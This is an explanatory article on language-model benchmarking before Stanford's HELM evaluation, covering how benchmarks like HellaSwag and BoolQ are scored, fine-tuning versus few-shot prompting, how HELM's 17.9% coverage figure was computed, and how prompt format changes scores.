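# How sparsely language models had been tested before Stanford's HELM evaluation

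## How were language models tested before 2022?

A language model is a computer system that takes in text and produces more text, such as the answer to a question or the next sentence of a story. Developers train it on a very large body of writing until it can estimate how likely any word is to follow the words before it. Researchers compare language models by running them on benchmarks. A benchmark consists of a fixed dataset, or a set of tasks, and a rule for scoring a model's answers.

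Hundreds of language benchmarks existed by 2022, and developers chose freely among them. In November of that year, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University published a large evaluation called HELM. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reported that earlier work had tested the average prominent model on only 17.9% of HELM's 16 core uses. This sparse testing had a good deal to do with how a single test works and who decided which tests to run.

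### From a question to a score

*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) contains 70,000 short, unfinished descriptions, each with four possible endings, one of them right. Of the descriptions, 25,000 came from video captions and 45,000 from the how-to website WikiHow. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and the researchers kept those that a classifier, but not people, found hard to spot.

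A year later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The paper includes one HellaSwag item as GPT-3 received it. The caption belongs to a video about making a cake. It mentions some cake pops on a display, then a woman and a girl making them in a kitchen, and stops after the word "They". The right ending is "bake them, then frost and decorate". In one wrong ending, the two taste the cake pops while putting them on plates.

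A person would simply pick one. GPT-3 assigns probabilities to text, so Brown and colleagues had to derive a choice from those. They gave the model the unfinished caption and computed how probable it made each of the four endings. Total probability would favour short endings, because every further word multiplies the total by a number below one. They therefore compared the endings per token, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. For an ending of n tokens t₁ … tₙ after a context c, this amounts to

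score = (1/n) × [log P(t₁ | c) + log P(t₂ | c, t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | c, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)]

The ending with the highest score counts as the model's answer, and accuracy is the share of test items for which that ending is the true one. Testers can compute the score in different ways. For three other datasets, Brown and colleagues divided the probability of each answer after the question by its probability after "Answer:" alone, because this did better on the questions they had set aside for tuning.

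GPT-3 reached 79.3% on HellaSwag. Random guessing gets 25%, the best system that Zellers and colleagues tested got 47.3%, and the majority vote of five crowdworkers got 95.6%. Such reference points differ a lot between datasets. For *BoolQ*, Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) gathered 16,000 yes-or-no questions from Google searches and paired each with a Wikipedia paragraph. One question is whether the San Jose Sharks have won a Stanley Cup. The paragraph mentions one appearance in the finals, which they lost, so the answer is no. About 62% of the answers are yes, so always answering yes scores about 62%. An accuracy of 65% would be well above chance on HellaSwag but barely better than always answering yes on BoolQ.

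### Fine-tuning and few-shot prompting

Until 2020, researchers usually fine-tuned a language model on a benchmark's own practice questions before testing it. In fine-tuning, the developer adjusts a general model's parameters using thousands to hundreds of thousands of solved examples of one task, until the model does that task well. Clark and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, first on a related dataset, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and then on 9,400 BoolQ questions. It scored 80.4%, compared with 90% for human annotators.

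Fine-tuning produces high scores, but it can be unclear what they measure. Zellers and colleagues showed this with SWAG, the predecessor of HellaSwag. After fine-tuning, BERT scored 86.7% on it, about as well as people. When the researchers deleted the descriptions and left only the four possible endings, BERT still scored 74.8%. They concluded that fine-tuning had mostly taught BERT to distinguish the style of human-written endings from that of machine-written ones.

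In few-shot prompting, the tester puts a few solved examples before the question in a single text, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. With an instruction and no examples, the procedure is called zero-shot. Brown and colleagues used 20 solved items for HellaSwag and between 10 and 100 for other tasks, depending on how many fitted into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 can take at once. They argued against fine-tuning partly because every new task needs a large new set of labelled examples, which is hard to collect for a task like critiquing a short story. They also worried about shortcuts of the kind SWAG had allowed, and they noted that people learn most language tasks from an instruction or a couple of examples.

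With few-shot prompting, GPT-3 often scored lower than fine-tuned systems. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, it averaged 71.8, while the best fine-tuned system had 89.0. It scored higher on some tests, correctly answering 71.2% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA from memory, compared with 60.5% for the best fine-tuned model that also answered from memory.

Prompting spread anyway. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), the paper on a family of models that Meta built to match GPT-3, describes prompting as the main way to evaluate language models since the GPT-3 paper, largely because it lets a tester cover many tasks without training for each. Adding a dataset meant writing a prompt and running the questions, rather than training the model again, so the labour of adding a test explains fewer of the missing results for models after 2020 than for earlier ones. But GPT-3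 was often too large for the servers where benchmark makers kept their secret test questions, and in those cases Brown and colleagues reported scores on the public development questions.

### From one dataset to large collections

Earlier, researchers usually worked on one dataset at a time. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and two colleagues at Stanford (2016) hired crowdworkers to write questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and mark the answers in the text, which produced 107,785 questions with answers. Their system scored 51.0 on a measure of overlap with the reference answer, while people scored 86.8. Within a few months another team had reached 70.3 on a slightly revised version of the dataset.

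A system that does well on SQuAD may not be able to do anything else. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) noted in *GLUE* that most systems for understanding language were designed for one specific task, and they wanted a benchmark to reward more general ones. GLUE has nine English tasks, which include judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is favourable, and whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The tasks use existing datasets that researchers already considered difficult and interesting. A public leaderboard ranked systems by their average score across the nine tasks.

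Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, reported that systems had passed non-expert humans on GLUE little more than a year after its release, so largely the same researchers put together a harder set of eight tasks, including BoolQ. SWAG stopped being a challenge just as quickly, which is why HellaSwag was created. This turnover affects any later count of who had tested what, since developers of models a year or two apart were often looking at different current benchmarks.

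The stated aims of *GLUE* and *SuperGLUE* include the phrases "general-purpose" and "general language understanding". According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), a critique of such claims, researchers came to treat the two benchmarks as a general marker of progress. Each has only eight or nine tasks, all in English, which is a small sample for measuring general progress.

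The test suite in the GPT-3 paper of May 2020 was much broader. Brown and colleagues ran the model on more than two dozen existing datasets, in nine groups, and their summary chart averages 42 benchmarks that use accuracy. They also invented tasks unlikely to appear in the training text, including ten kinds of arithmetic problem and several kinds of word unscrambling. Employees of the company that built GPT-3 assembled the suite.

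Two more collections followed: the evaluation harness from the non-profit research group EleutherAI in 2021 and BIG-bench in 2022. Liang and colleagues class both with the GPT-3 suite as large collections, bigger than SuperGLUE. They also point out that each was still a set of datasets, that each dataset had one standard format and one main metric, usually accuracy, and that nobody had first written down what the collection was supposed to cover. Without that, readers could not tell what was missing.

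### What a paper announcing a model reported

Developers normally announced a language model with a paper that included tables of benchmark scores. They chose the benchmarks themselves, and no rule required them to run any particular test. Liang and colleagues give the lack of an evaluation standard as one of their reasons for building HELM. The papers on GPT-3 and OPT are useful to compare because they should be unusually alike, since Zhang and colleagues set out to reproduce GPT-3 and reused GPT-3's prompts.

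| Kind of test | GPT-3, Brown and colleagues, 2020 | OPT, Zhang and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense, story endings, ambiguous pronouns | HellaSwag and seven others | the same eight |
| SuperGLUE | all eight tasks | all eight tasks |
| Facts from memory | three datasets | none |
| Translation | six directions | none |
| Further reading comprehension | five datasets, SQuAD 2.0 among them | none |
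| Arithmetic and word puzzles | the authors' own tasks | none |
| Conversation | none | five datasets |
| Bias, hate speech, toxic output | a preliminary analysis by the authors | four benchmarks and two tests of safety in dialogue |

All 16 of OPT's standard tasks come from the GPT-3 paper, but the two papers have few other tests in common. This is partly because the bias and toxicity benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used were, as they note, not yet available when Brown and colleagues wrote. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-3 on several of these benchmarks through OpenAI's paid interface. On CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its counterpart, GPT-3 scored 67.2 and OPT 69.5, where higher is worse. OPT was also more likely than GPT-3 to produce toxic text, so developers did not always choose tests that favored their own models. The GPT-3 scores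 may not reflect the original model, though, because Zhang and colleagues suspected that the paid interface might include safety controls that the original lacked.

Brown and colleagues also explained some of their omissions. They skipped four common tests based on Wikipedia because GPT-3's training text contained all of them, which would have made the scores meaningless. It is harder to tell why Zhang and colleagues dropped translation and arithmetic. Other papers had fewer tests in common than these two, and Liang and colleagues found two major models whose original papers had no test dataset in common.

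Tests of language models usually measured accuracy, and other qualities were tested separately, if at all. The OPT paper (Zhang et al.) reports only accuracy on its 16 standard tasks. It leaves out a second measure that is standard for two of the SuperGLUE tasks so as to report accuracy throughout. It measures toxicity on a separate dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, so it does not report accuracy and toxicity for the same task.

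### Why gaps matter more for a general-purpose model

When a system is built for one task, that task mostly determines how to test it. A classifier of film reviews needs a test on film reviews but not on translation. GPT-3 was not built for a single task. Brown and colleagues described useful language tasks as ranging from correcting grammar to critiquing a short story, and few-shot prompting was meant to let users set up a new task by typing a few examples. In 2020 nobody, including OpenAI, had a complete list of what people would use GPT-3 for.

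GPT-3's developers did not deliberately build in each of its abilities. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants in a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that its capabilities came merely from a larger model and more training text. One participant compared the work to large particle-accelerator experiments, which need many kinds of specialist, and thought one team should continually probe the model for problems such as bias and misuse. GPT-3 had no specification, so this probing would differ from checking a product against one.

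GPT-3's scores give mixed support to the idea that a general model's abilities rise and fall together, in which case a handful of tests would be enough. Brown and colleagues found that performance on most tasks improved fairly smoothly with the size of the model. But its scores on two tasks from the SuperGLUE collection were far apart. GPT-3 scored 92.0% on COPA, which tests reasoning about causes and effects, and took second place on the leaderboard. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, about what random guessing would score. The researchers tried several phrasings of WiC and none worked. Arithmetic performance jumped suddenly between the version with 13 billion parameters and the one with 175 billion, so tests on the smaller model would have been a poor guide to the larger. These results cover only a few tasks and one family of models,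 too little to establish how well one score predicts another in general, but they make it risky to assume that an untested ability resembles the tested ones.

Liang and colleagues argue that nobody can consider all the uses of a language model, or all the qualities one might want in it. They instead wrote a structured list of uses and qualities, chose part of it to measure, and stated which parts they had left out.

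## What did Stanford count, and what does 17.9% mean?

Liang and colleagues chose to measure part of their list. The 17.9% is a share of only 16 datasets from that part, so it depends heavily on how they picked those 16.

### From a map of uses to 16 scenarios

HELM calls a use of a language model a "scenario", which combines a task, a domain and a language. The domain covers the kind of text, who wrote it or whom it concerns, and when it dates from. One example in the paper is answering questions about English clinical notes that doctors write today. Another is detecting toxic Arabic tweets from Egypt. In practice, a dataset of test inputs with reference answers represents each scenario.

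To list the tasks, Liang and colleagues took the subject areas of ACL 2022, a major conference on language processing, and wrote down the usual tasks in each, including translation, summarization and labelling parts of speech. They admit that choosing the usual tasks took some judgement, and that customers had already found uses for commercial models that language researchers had not traditionally studied.

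They then dropped translation and image captioning from the list, because these do not suit a model that handles only English text. They also dropped tasks that users rarely meet directly, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and left conversation to a separate study. That left five tasks, and they added a sixth, miscellaneous text classification, to represent the many different sorting jobs people use language software for.

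Pairing every task with every kind of text would have produced too many tests, so Liang and colleagues tried to cover tasks and kinds of text separately. As a result, HELM's core list covers summarization only for news articles and sentiment analysis only for film reviews.

| Task | Core scenarios | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | NaturalQuestions (Google searches) with a supporting text and again without one; NarrativeQA (books and film scripts); QuAC (questions in a conversation); BoolQ; HellaSwag; OpenBookQA (basic science); TruthfulQA (common misconceptions); MMLU (57 subjects) | 9 |
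| Information retrieval | MS MARCO, which asks for a ranking of web passages by relevance to a query, in a regular version and a more carefully annotated one called TREC | 2 |
| Summarization | CNN/DailyMail; XSUM | 2 |
| Sentiment analysis | IMDB (film reviews) | 1 |
| Toxicity detection | CivilComments (reader comments on news sites) | 1 |
| Miscellaneous text classification | RAFT (11 practical jobs, such as sorting bank customers' queries) | 1 |

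Some of these choices had little to do with what earlier researchers had used. Liang and colleagues had the engineering time for only one sentiment dataset, and they picked IMDB because it comes with a set of reviews edited to change the right answer, which one of their metrics required. They picked CivilComments because it records which demographic groups a comment mentions.

Each scenario has the same weight in the 17.9%, whatever its size. MMLU, with 57 subject tests, counts as one scenario, and NaturalQuestions counts as two. Nine of the 16 scenarios are question answering. A model with results on only three of those nine would have a coverage of 18.8%, slightly above the average, despite having no results on five of the six tasks. Liang and colleagues call the 16 scenarios "core" only because they measured a whole range of metrics on them, and do not claim that these scenarios are more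 fundamental than others.

HELM also has 26 targeted scenarios, each aimed at a specific skill or risk. They fall into seven groups: linguistic understanding, knowledge, reasoning, memorization of copyrighted text, disinformation, bias and toxicity. In WikiFact, the model completes simple statements of fact, such as "The capital of France is". In LegalSupport, it decides which of two court cases better supports an argument. In the copyright test, the researchers give it the opening of a passage from a book and measure how much of the rest it reproduces. The targeted scenarios bring HELM's total to 42, but they don't count toward the 17.9%.

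### Seven kinds of metric

Liang and colleagues put together the list of qualities in much the same way. They went through the topics of the main AI conferences and found 32 qualities that researchers want in a system, from accuracy to emotional intelligence. They kept the seven that a tester can measure from a model's inputs and outputs alone. That ruled out privacy, because measuring it requires knowing how the developer built the model, and accountability, which depends on the society around the model.

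| Metric | What it measures | Core scenarios with this metric, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the model is right, or the nearest equivalent, such as word overlap with a reference summary | 16 |
| Calibration | Whether the model's probabilities match its success rate: of 1,000 answers that it rates 70% likely, about 700 should be right | 14 |
| Robustness | Worst-case accuracy when the input contains things like typos or unusual capitalization | 14 |
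| Fairness | Worst-case accuracy when the input switches to African American English or swaps terms for race or gender, plus accuracy gaps between groups where the data allow | 14 |
| Bias | How unevenly the model's own text mentions social groups or links them with stereotyped terms, such as occupations | 12 |
| Toxicity | The share of the model's texts that an automatic classifier, Perspective API, labels toxic | 12 |
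| Efficiency | The time, energy and carbon emissions that training and running the model take | 16 |

Seven metrics on 16 scenarios make 112 pairs, and the last column adds up to 98 of them, or 87.5%. Eight of the 14 missing pairs are bias and toxicity on four multiple-choice datasets, where the model writes no text that could be biased or toxic. The other six are calibration, robustness and fairness on the two summarization datasets. Liang and colleagues doubted that altering a long article would give a valid measurement of robustness or fairness.

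### How a cell counts as filled

To see what earlier work had covered, Liang and colleagues drew a grid with a row for each core scenario and a column for each model. They ticked a cell if anyone had published a result for that model on that scenario. The result could come from the model's developer or from a later paper by someone else, and the test could use fine-tuning, a few solved examples or neither. For example, T5, a Google model from 2019, has a tick for HellaSwag because a 2022 paper about another Google model, UL2, included T5 in its tests.

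A small grid with three invented models shows how the rule works.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | ✓ (developer, fine-tuned) | | |
| HellaSwag | ✓ (another team, few-shot) | ✓ (developer, few-shot) | |
| IMDB | | | |
| XSUM | | | |

Model A has results on two of four scenarios (50%), model B on one (25%) and model C on none. The average coverage is 25%, the same as the share of all 12 cells that hold a tick. If a second team repeats model B's HellaSwag test, coverage doesn't change, because that cell already has a tick. If model C's developer has run all four tests but published no results, model C's column stays empty.

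Suppose an outside team now tries to run every model on every scenario, but its HellaSwag test needs answer probabilities, which model C does not give. Then 11 of 12 cells have ticks, and the average rises to 91.7%. The average does not show how the ticks are spread. Three ticks would also give 25% if they were all in one column or all in one row.

The published grid has 28 columns, although HELM covered 30 models. Liang and colleagues explain in an appendix that it is a 16 × 28 extract from a full grid of 42 scenarios and 30 models. The column headings leave out OpenAI's two code-writing models, which Liang and colleagues ran on reasoning tests. The percentages also fit only 28 columns. With 30, those two models would leave 32 of 480 cells empty, and coverage after HELM could not exceed 93.3%, which is below the reported figure. Only 28 models were therefore densely tested on the core set,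 not all 30 as the paper's summary says.

Liang and colleagues give percentages rather than numbers of ticks, but the numbers can be worked out. Sixteen scenarios and 28 models make 448 cells. The only number of ticks that rounds to 17.9% is 80, and the only one that rounds to 96.0% is 430. Eighty ticks over 28 models is 2.9 per model, so the average model had published results on about three of the 16 scenarios.

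When each model is tested on so few scenarios, two models rarely have many in common. If each had three scenarios picked at random from the 16, they would share 3 × 3 / 16 on average, or a little over half a scenario, and in about 51% of cases they would share none. In practice, developers favored a few datasets such as HellaSwag and BoolQ, so some pairs of models shared more scenarios than this and others shared fewer.

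### The remaining 4%

HELM left 18 cells empty, and Liang and colleagues attributed all of them to technical problems with particular models. Five models (T0++, T5, UL2, GLM and YaLM) did not give the probabilities that some scenarios need, including HellaSwag and MS MARCO. AI21 Labs' interface returned an error for two of the company's models on NaturalQuestions without the supporting text. It also returned wrong probabilities for all three of the company's models, so Liang and colleagues withheld those models' results on both versions of MS MARCO. The AI21 problems account for eight empty cells. The other ten would be two scenarios for each of the five models without probabilities.

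The rise from 17.9% to 96.0% understates how much more comparable the results became, because a tick before HELM could stand for any test at all. For HELM, Liang and colleagues gave every model the same prompts with up to five solved examples, used up to 1,000 test questions per dataset, and ran each test three times with different examples. Across all 42 scenarios, this took about 17.4 million queries, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 GPU hours for the open ones.

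The 96.0% is also a share of a short list. In *Language Models are Changing AI*, Stanford's announcement of the project, Bommasani, Liang and Lee name some things the first version left out: languages other than English, newer uses such as copywriting, and any measure of how people and models work together. The paper adds others, including planning, spam and fraud. HELM had not tested even the models with all 16 ticks on any of these.

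### Scenarios, not pairs of scenario and metric

The 17.9% counts scenarios only. It can be misread as a share of all the measurements HELM made possible, because the paper's summary mentions the seven metrics and the 16 scenarios just before it. A model with only an accuracy score on BoolQ counts as tested on BoolQ, even if nobody has measured its calibration, robustness or fairness there.

The 87.5% does concern pairs of scenario and metric, but it describes HELM's own design. Liang and colleagues give no matching figure for earlier work, so the 87.5% has no published baseline.

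The share of possible measurements made before HELM can be roughly estimated by assuming that each earlier test reported a single metric, usually accuracy. The 28 models, 16 scenarios and seven metrics make 3,136 possible measurements, so the 80 ticks would cover 2.6% of them. If earlier tests had reported two metrics on average, the share would be 5.1%. Leaving out the 14 scenario-metric pairs that HELM itself skipped raises the single-metric figure to 2.9%. HELM made roughly 84% of the 3,136 measurements, because it covered 96.0% of the model-scenario pairs and 87.5% of the scenario-metric pairs.

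The single-metric assumption is reasonable for most of the datasets on the list, as the accuracy-only results in the OPT paper suggest. But 2.6% would be a poor estimate of how much developers had tested for bias and toxicity, because they mostly used separate datasets for that. None of the OPT paper's tests for harms is on HELM's core list, for example, so they don't count toward either percentage. Liang and colleagues would answer that a toxicity score from a special dataset does not show how toxic a model is when it answers questions or summarizes the news, which is why they measured bias and toxicity on the same scenarios.

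### Everything that anyone had tested

Liang and colleagues also made a much wider count, independent of their own 16 scenarios. They listed the datasets in every major evaluation of language models they could find. Most of these evaluations are papers that introduced a model, from early systems such as BERT to PaLM, a large Google model from 2022 that HELM could not include. The rest are general test collections such as SuperGLUE and BIG-bench. Liang and colleagues report 33 earlier evaluations and 405 different datasets.

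The 33 works appear to include HELM, which has its own row in the table, so there were probably 32 earlier ones. If the 405 datasets also include HELM's, the earlier works used somewhat fewer. Neither correction changes the overall finding much.

Half of HELM's 42 scenarios, 21 in total, appeared in none of the earlier works. The appendix counts these among all 42, while the paper's introduction and Bommasani and colleagues place them among the 26 targeted ones. Some could not have been used before because Liang and colleagues created the datasets themselves, including WikiFact and LegalSupport. Others had existed for years, such as the International Corpus of English, a collection of texts from countries including India, Jamaica and Kenya.

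The table also gives the number of datasets in each evaluation, which varies widely. PaLM's paper used 262 and the GPT-3 paper used 37. The entries for Cohere's models and LaMDA, another Google model, are zero. Among the 29 papers and documents that introduced models, the median is 14 datasets, or 3.5% of 405. The average is 6.0%, and PaLM accounts for more than a third of that.

### Did Stanford choose a convenient list?

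Stanford wrote the list in 2022, limited it to English, and then measured earlier work against it, so developers could hardly have followed it when they tested their models. A fair objection is that 17.9% reflects Stanford's choice of datasets more than how thoroughly those models had been tested.

A model could have low coverage of HELM's core list and still have been tested a lot on other datasets. Liang and colleagues count 37 datasets in the GPT-3 paper, but the core list has only 16 entries, so more than half of GPT-3's tests could not have earned a tick, however useful they were. Translation and arithmetic are not on the list. A developer who tested sentiment analysis on the film reviews in GLUE also gets no tick, because HELM's film reviews come from IMDB.

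Some of the 16 rows were also unlikely to have many ticks. In the two information retrieval scenarios, the model judges each candidate passage in a separate query, which is expensive. Liang and colleagues say that researchers using few-shot prompting had given the task very little attention, and they call their own method unorthodox and a proof of concept. Three more datasets (TruthfulQA, MMLU and RAFT) are dated 2021 in HELM's references, too late for the original T5 and GPT-3 papers.

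Without these five rows, the grid has 11 × 28 = 308 cells. Coverage would then be at most 26.0%, which assumes, most favorably to the objection, that none of the 80 ticks fell in the removed rows. So even on a list limited to older datasets and more familiar tasks, about three quarters of the cells would be empty.

The restriction to English lowers coverage for some models. BLOOM's developers trained it on 46 languages, GLM's on Chinese as well as English, and YaLM's on Russian, but tests in languages other than English do not count. Still, a list that represented the world's languages fairly would almost certainly have lowered the average, because most tests were in English. Liang and colleagues mention Fula, a West African language with more than 65 million speakers and few if any datasets for language software.

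The average also depends on which models have columns. Stanford could include only models it had access to, which left out PaLM, with its 262 datasets. Different sizes of the same model have separate columns, and the 28 columns come from only 15 families. Cohere has four columns, and its documentation had no test results. Without those four, coverage would be at most 20.8%.

The count of 405 datasets avoids part of the objection. These are datasets that other researchers chose to run, in any language, so Stanford's preferences matter only in deciding which works were major. A typical model paper still covered only a few percent of them. Even without BIG-bench, which contributes 208 datasets and appeared only in 2022, 197 remain, and the median of 14 is at most about 7% of those. Researchers were mostly testing different things, regardless of Stanford's list. Liang and colleagues also found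 that the original papers on T5 and Anthropic's model had no dataset in common, which is true whatever goes on the core list.

The wider count does not justify the figure of 17.9%, however. Its columns are papers rather than models, so it leaves out many of the tests other people ran later, which the 16-scenario grid includes, and the two percentages are not directly comparable. Many of the 405 datasets also test much the same thing, so nobody would want to run every model on all of them. The wider count shows that testing was scattered, but not how many of HELM's 368 empty cells were worth filling.

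## Which models and tests were missing, and could the existing scores be compared?

Published results covered 80 pairings of a model with one of the 16 core scenarios, so the average scenario had results for five of the 28 models. Liang and colleagues found that only a few scenarios, including BoolQ and HellaSwag, had results for a considerable number of models, and that several had none. If "several" means three, the other 13 averaged about six models each, with the popular ones above that average.

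### Popular tests and empty rows

BoolQ and HellaSwag probably became popular because researchers tended to copy whole collections of datasets. BoolQ is part of SuperGLUE, and HellaSwag is part of the GPT-3 suite, from which the OPT team took their standard tasks. The wider count of 405 datasets fits this explanation, since Liang and colleagues give HellaSwag and many GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks as examples of frequent datasets.

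Liang and colleagues do not name the empty scenarios in their text. The two versions of MS MARCO are likely candidates because the task takes a lot of computation and had received little attention. HELM had each model judge at least 30 passages for a single search query, so one test item takes as much computation as 30 or more items elsewhere. Liang and colleagues knew of one recent study that had addressed the task, by Sachan and colleagues in 2022.

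### Models with little or nothing in common

Before HELM, it was very hard to tell how much better Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model was than T5, the 11-billion-parameter model Google had published two years earlier, because the original papers had no dataset in common. Other researchers could later test T5 on more datasets, as the UL2 team did with HellaSwag, because anyone can download the model. Nobody could test Anthropic's model without the company's permission.

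Liang and colleagues sort models into three kinds by access. Anyone can download the weights (the trained parameters) of an open model. Outsiders can use a limited-access model only through its developer's interface, usually for a fee, and they normally cannot use a closed model at all. The table below shows access alongside the number of datasets that Liang and colleagues counted in each developer's own paper or documentation.

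| Model or family | Access | Datasets in the developer's paper or documentation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | limited | 37 |
| OPT (Meta) | open | 27 |
| T5 (Google) | open | 18 |
| J1 (AI21 Labs) | limited | 12, but no results for J1-Grande |
| Anthropic's 52-billion model | closed | 9 |
| TNLG v2 (Microsoft and NVIDIA) | closed | 9 |
| YaLM (Yandex) | open | 1 |
| Cohere's models | limited | 0 |

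Liang and colleagues found no public results for three models: J1-Grande, Cohere xlarge and YaLM. The lack of results for J1-Grande seems to be because AI21 Labs trained it after the smallest and largest J1 models. AI21 Labs also changed the training procedure in ways it did not disclose, so the scores for those two models are only a rough guide to J1-Grande's performance.

The claim that YaLM had no public results doesn't quite fit the table, which lists one dataset for the model. Bommasani and colleagues wrote more cautiously that YaLM and two other models "essentially" had no public results.

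A model with no earlier test results could still be strong. When Liang and colleagues ran HellaSwag themselves, Cohere xlarge scored 81.1%, the second-best of the models they tested, behind OpenAI's text-davinci-002 at 81.5%.

### Fine-tuned scores and prompted scores

Two models' scores on the same test were not always comparable. T5 and GPT-3 both had HellaSwag scores, but researchers had fine-tuned T5 on the dataset, while Brown and colleagues had only included 20 solved items in GPT-3's prompt. A difference between the scores could therefore come from the models themselves or from T5's extra training. Outsiders could not easily fine-tune GPT-3 to match, because the usual method requires direct access to a model's parameters, which users of a paid interface don't have.

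Liang and colleagues use this example but stress that they are not accusing any individual paper of testing improperly. Few-shot prompting was not yet popular when Google's researchers wrote about T5, so they could hardly have chosen it to make later comparisons possible.

Researchers also prompted models in different ways. Brown and colleagues picked different solved examples for each test question, while Liang and colleagues used the same few examples for every question in a run, which they considered closer to the situation of a user who has only a few. Reusing the same examples also makes the score depend more on which ones the tester draws.

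### How much a prompt can change a score

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) measured how much such details matter. They varied one part of the prompt at a time: the format (the wording around the examples), the set of solved examples, or the order of those examples.

Their main experiment used SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, half positive and half negative. The model was a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters. They kept the prompt format fixed, drew ten different sets of four reviews with their correct labels, and tested the model on all 24 possible orders of each set. The model's answer was whichever of the words "Positive" and "Negative" it gave the higher probability of coming next.

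Changing only the order of the examples could move accuracy from 54.3%, about what guessing would get, to 93.4%. Even with two examples, the model got 88.5% when the negative review came before the positive one and 51.3% when they were swapped.

Zhao and colleagues traced these swings to three habits of the model:

- It favored answers that were frequent in the prompt.
- It favored answers near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, it answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time.
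- It favored words that were common in its training text. When sorting articles into 14 equally frequent topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

All three biases push the answers in one direction without necessarily affecting the model's ability to tell good reviews from bad ones. With one prompt that Zhao and colleagues examined, the model leaned towards "Positive" and made many mistakes. It would have been right 94% of the time if it had answered "Positive" only when its probability for that word was above 68%, instead of the usual 50%, so its low score was mostly due to the prompt.

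They also found a cheap correction. The tester replaces the review with something meaningless, such as "N/A", and records the model's answer. In their example it gave "Positive" 61.8% and "Negative" 38.2%, though neither answer makes sense. The tester then divides the probabilities for every real review by these numbers. Suppose that the model gives a review 58% for "Positive" and 42% for "Negative". The corrected values are 0.58 / 0.618 ≈ 0.94 and 0.42 / 0.382 ≈ 1.10, so the answer changes to "Negative". With four examples, this raised the small model's average accuracy on SST-2 from 59.1% to 79.9%. (Zhao and colleagues call the correction calibration, but it is different from HELM's calibration metric.)

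The most dramatic numbers come from a small version of GPT-3, and the full-size model was much steadier on this test. With four examples it averaged 93.6%, and its accuracy typically varied by about 3 points between sets of examples, compared with about 10 for the small version. But on CB, a SuperGLUE task about whether one statement follows from another, the full-size model averaged 45.2% and varied by about 19 points. A tester would therefore have to check each dataset, even with a large model.

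### The swing from 30% to 80%

Liang and colleagues mention that one model's accuracy on one dataset swung from 30% to 80%, and they cite Zhao and colleagues next to these numbers. But the numbers come from Liang and colleagues' own experiment on a different question. It tested what happens when the same multiple-choice items are presented in different ways.

Brown and colleagues had used the first two methods, which score each possible answer separately, with or without a correction for how probable the answer is by itself. In the third, the model sees all the answers together, as in a multiple-choice exam, and chooses one. The table shows the accuracy of Meta's OPT and Anthropic's model under each method. OpenBookQA is the science test on HELM's core list.

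| Method | OPT on HellaSwag | OPT on OpenBookQA | Anthropic's model on OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer separately | 79.1% | 44.6% | 44.4% |
| Each answer separately, with correction | 54.8% | 58.6% | 55.8% |
| All answers together | 30.2% | 30.9% | 69.6% |

On HellaSwag, switching from separate queries to the exam format takes OPT from one of the most accurate models to barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The exam format also included five solved examples, while the separate queries had none. That probably doesn't explain the drop, since models in HELM usually did better with an example than without one. The methods ranked in the same order on HellaSwag for all six models in this experiment. This makes sense because the items are unfinished texts, and the separate queries measure how well each ending continues the text.

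The OpenBookQA results are more troubling for anyone comparing models. OPT and Anthropic's model are nearly tied under either of the first two methods. When all the answers are presented together, Anthropic's model leads by almost 39 points. If each model gets its own best method, the lead is 11 points. So two papers could competently test the same two models on the same questions and disagree about whether the models really differ.

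Smaller changes in a prompt's wording could also sharply lower one model's score without hurting another's. With one variant, Anthropic's model got 67.3% on NaturalQuestions with a supporting text, while BLOOM fell to 8.5% from its usual score of about 60%. Liang and colleagues suspected that some such changes interact badly with the way a particular model splits text into tokens.

The choice of solved examples usually mattered less. Liang and colleagues repeated their tests with three different sets of examples, and for 24 of 28 models the typical gap between the best and worst set was under 3 points. NaturalQuestions with a supporting text was again an exception. The full-size GPT-3 scored 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 there with the three sets, on a scale from 0 to 1.

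Published scores were probably less erratic than these experiments suggest, because a developer who saw 30% on HellaSwag would suspect the prompt and try another. Developers who tune prompts this way report something close to their model's best score, but their results are comparable only if they all tried about equally hard. Readers had no way to check that, so a gap of a few points between scores in two papers was weak evidence about which model was better.

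HELM's uniform prompts remove the differences in effort, but they don't suit every model equally. Liang and colleagues point out that T5's developers didn't design it to learn from examples in a prompt or to follow instructions, and that BigScience designed T0++, which it built from T5, to work without examples. They say the results on multiple-choice questions fundamentally challenge the idea of fair standardization, and they recommend that developers state how others should test their models.

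### Which earlier scores Stanford considered comparable

Liang and colleagues published their full grid with their code. Each filled cell in it gives the main result from earlier work, such as an accuracy, while the printed extract has only a tick. A colour shows whether they considered the earlier test comparable to their own and, if so, how the two scores compare. They used these comparisons partly to check their own work, since an unexpected difference from a published score could point to a mistake in their setup.

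The appendix that describes this grid does not give the number of earlier results that were comparable with HELM's. The share of cells with a comparable result must have been below 17.9%, because some ticks, like T5's on HellaSwag, came from fine-tuning. How far below is unclear from the paper.

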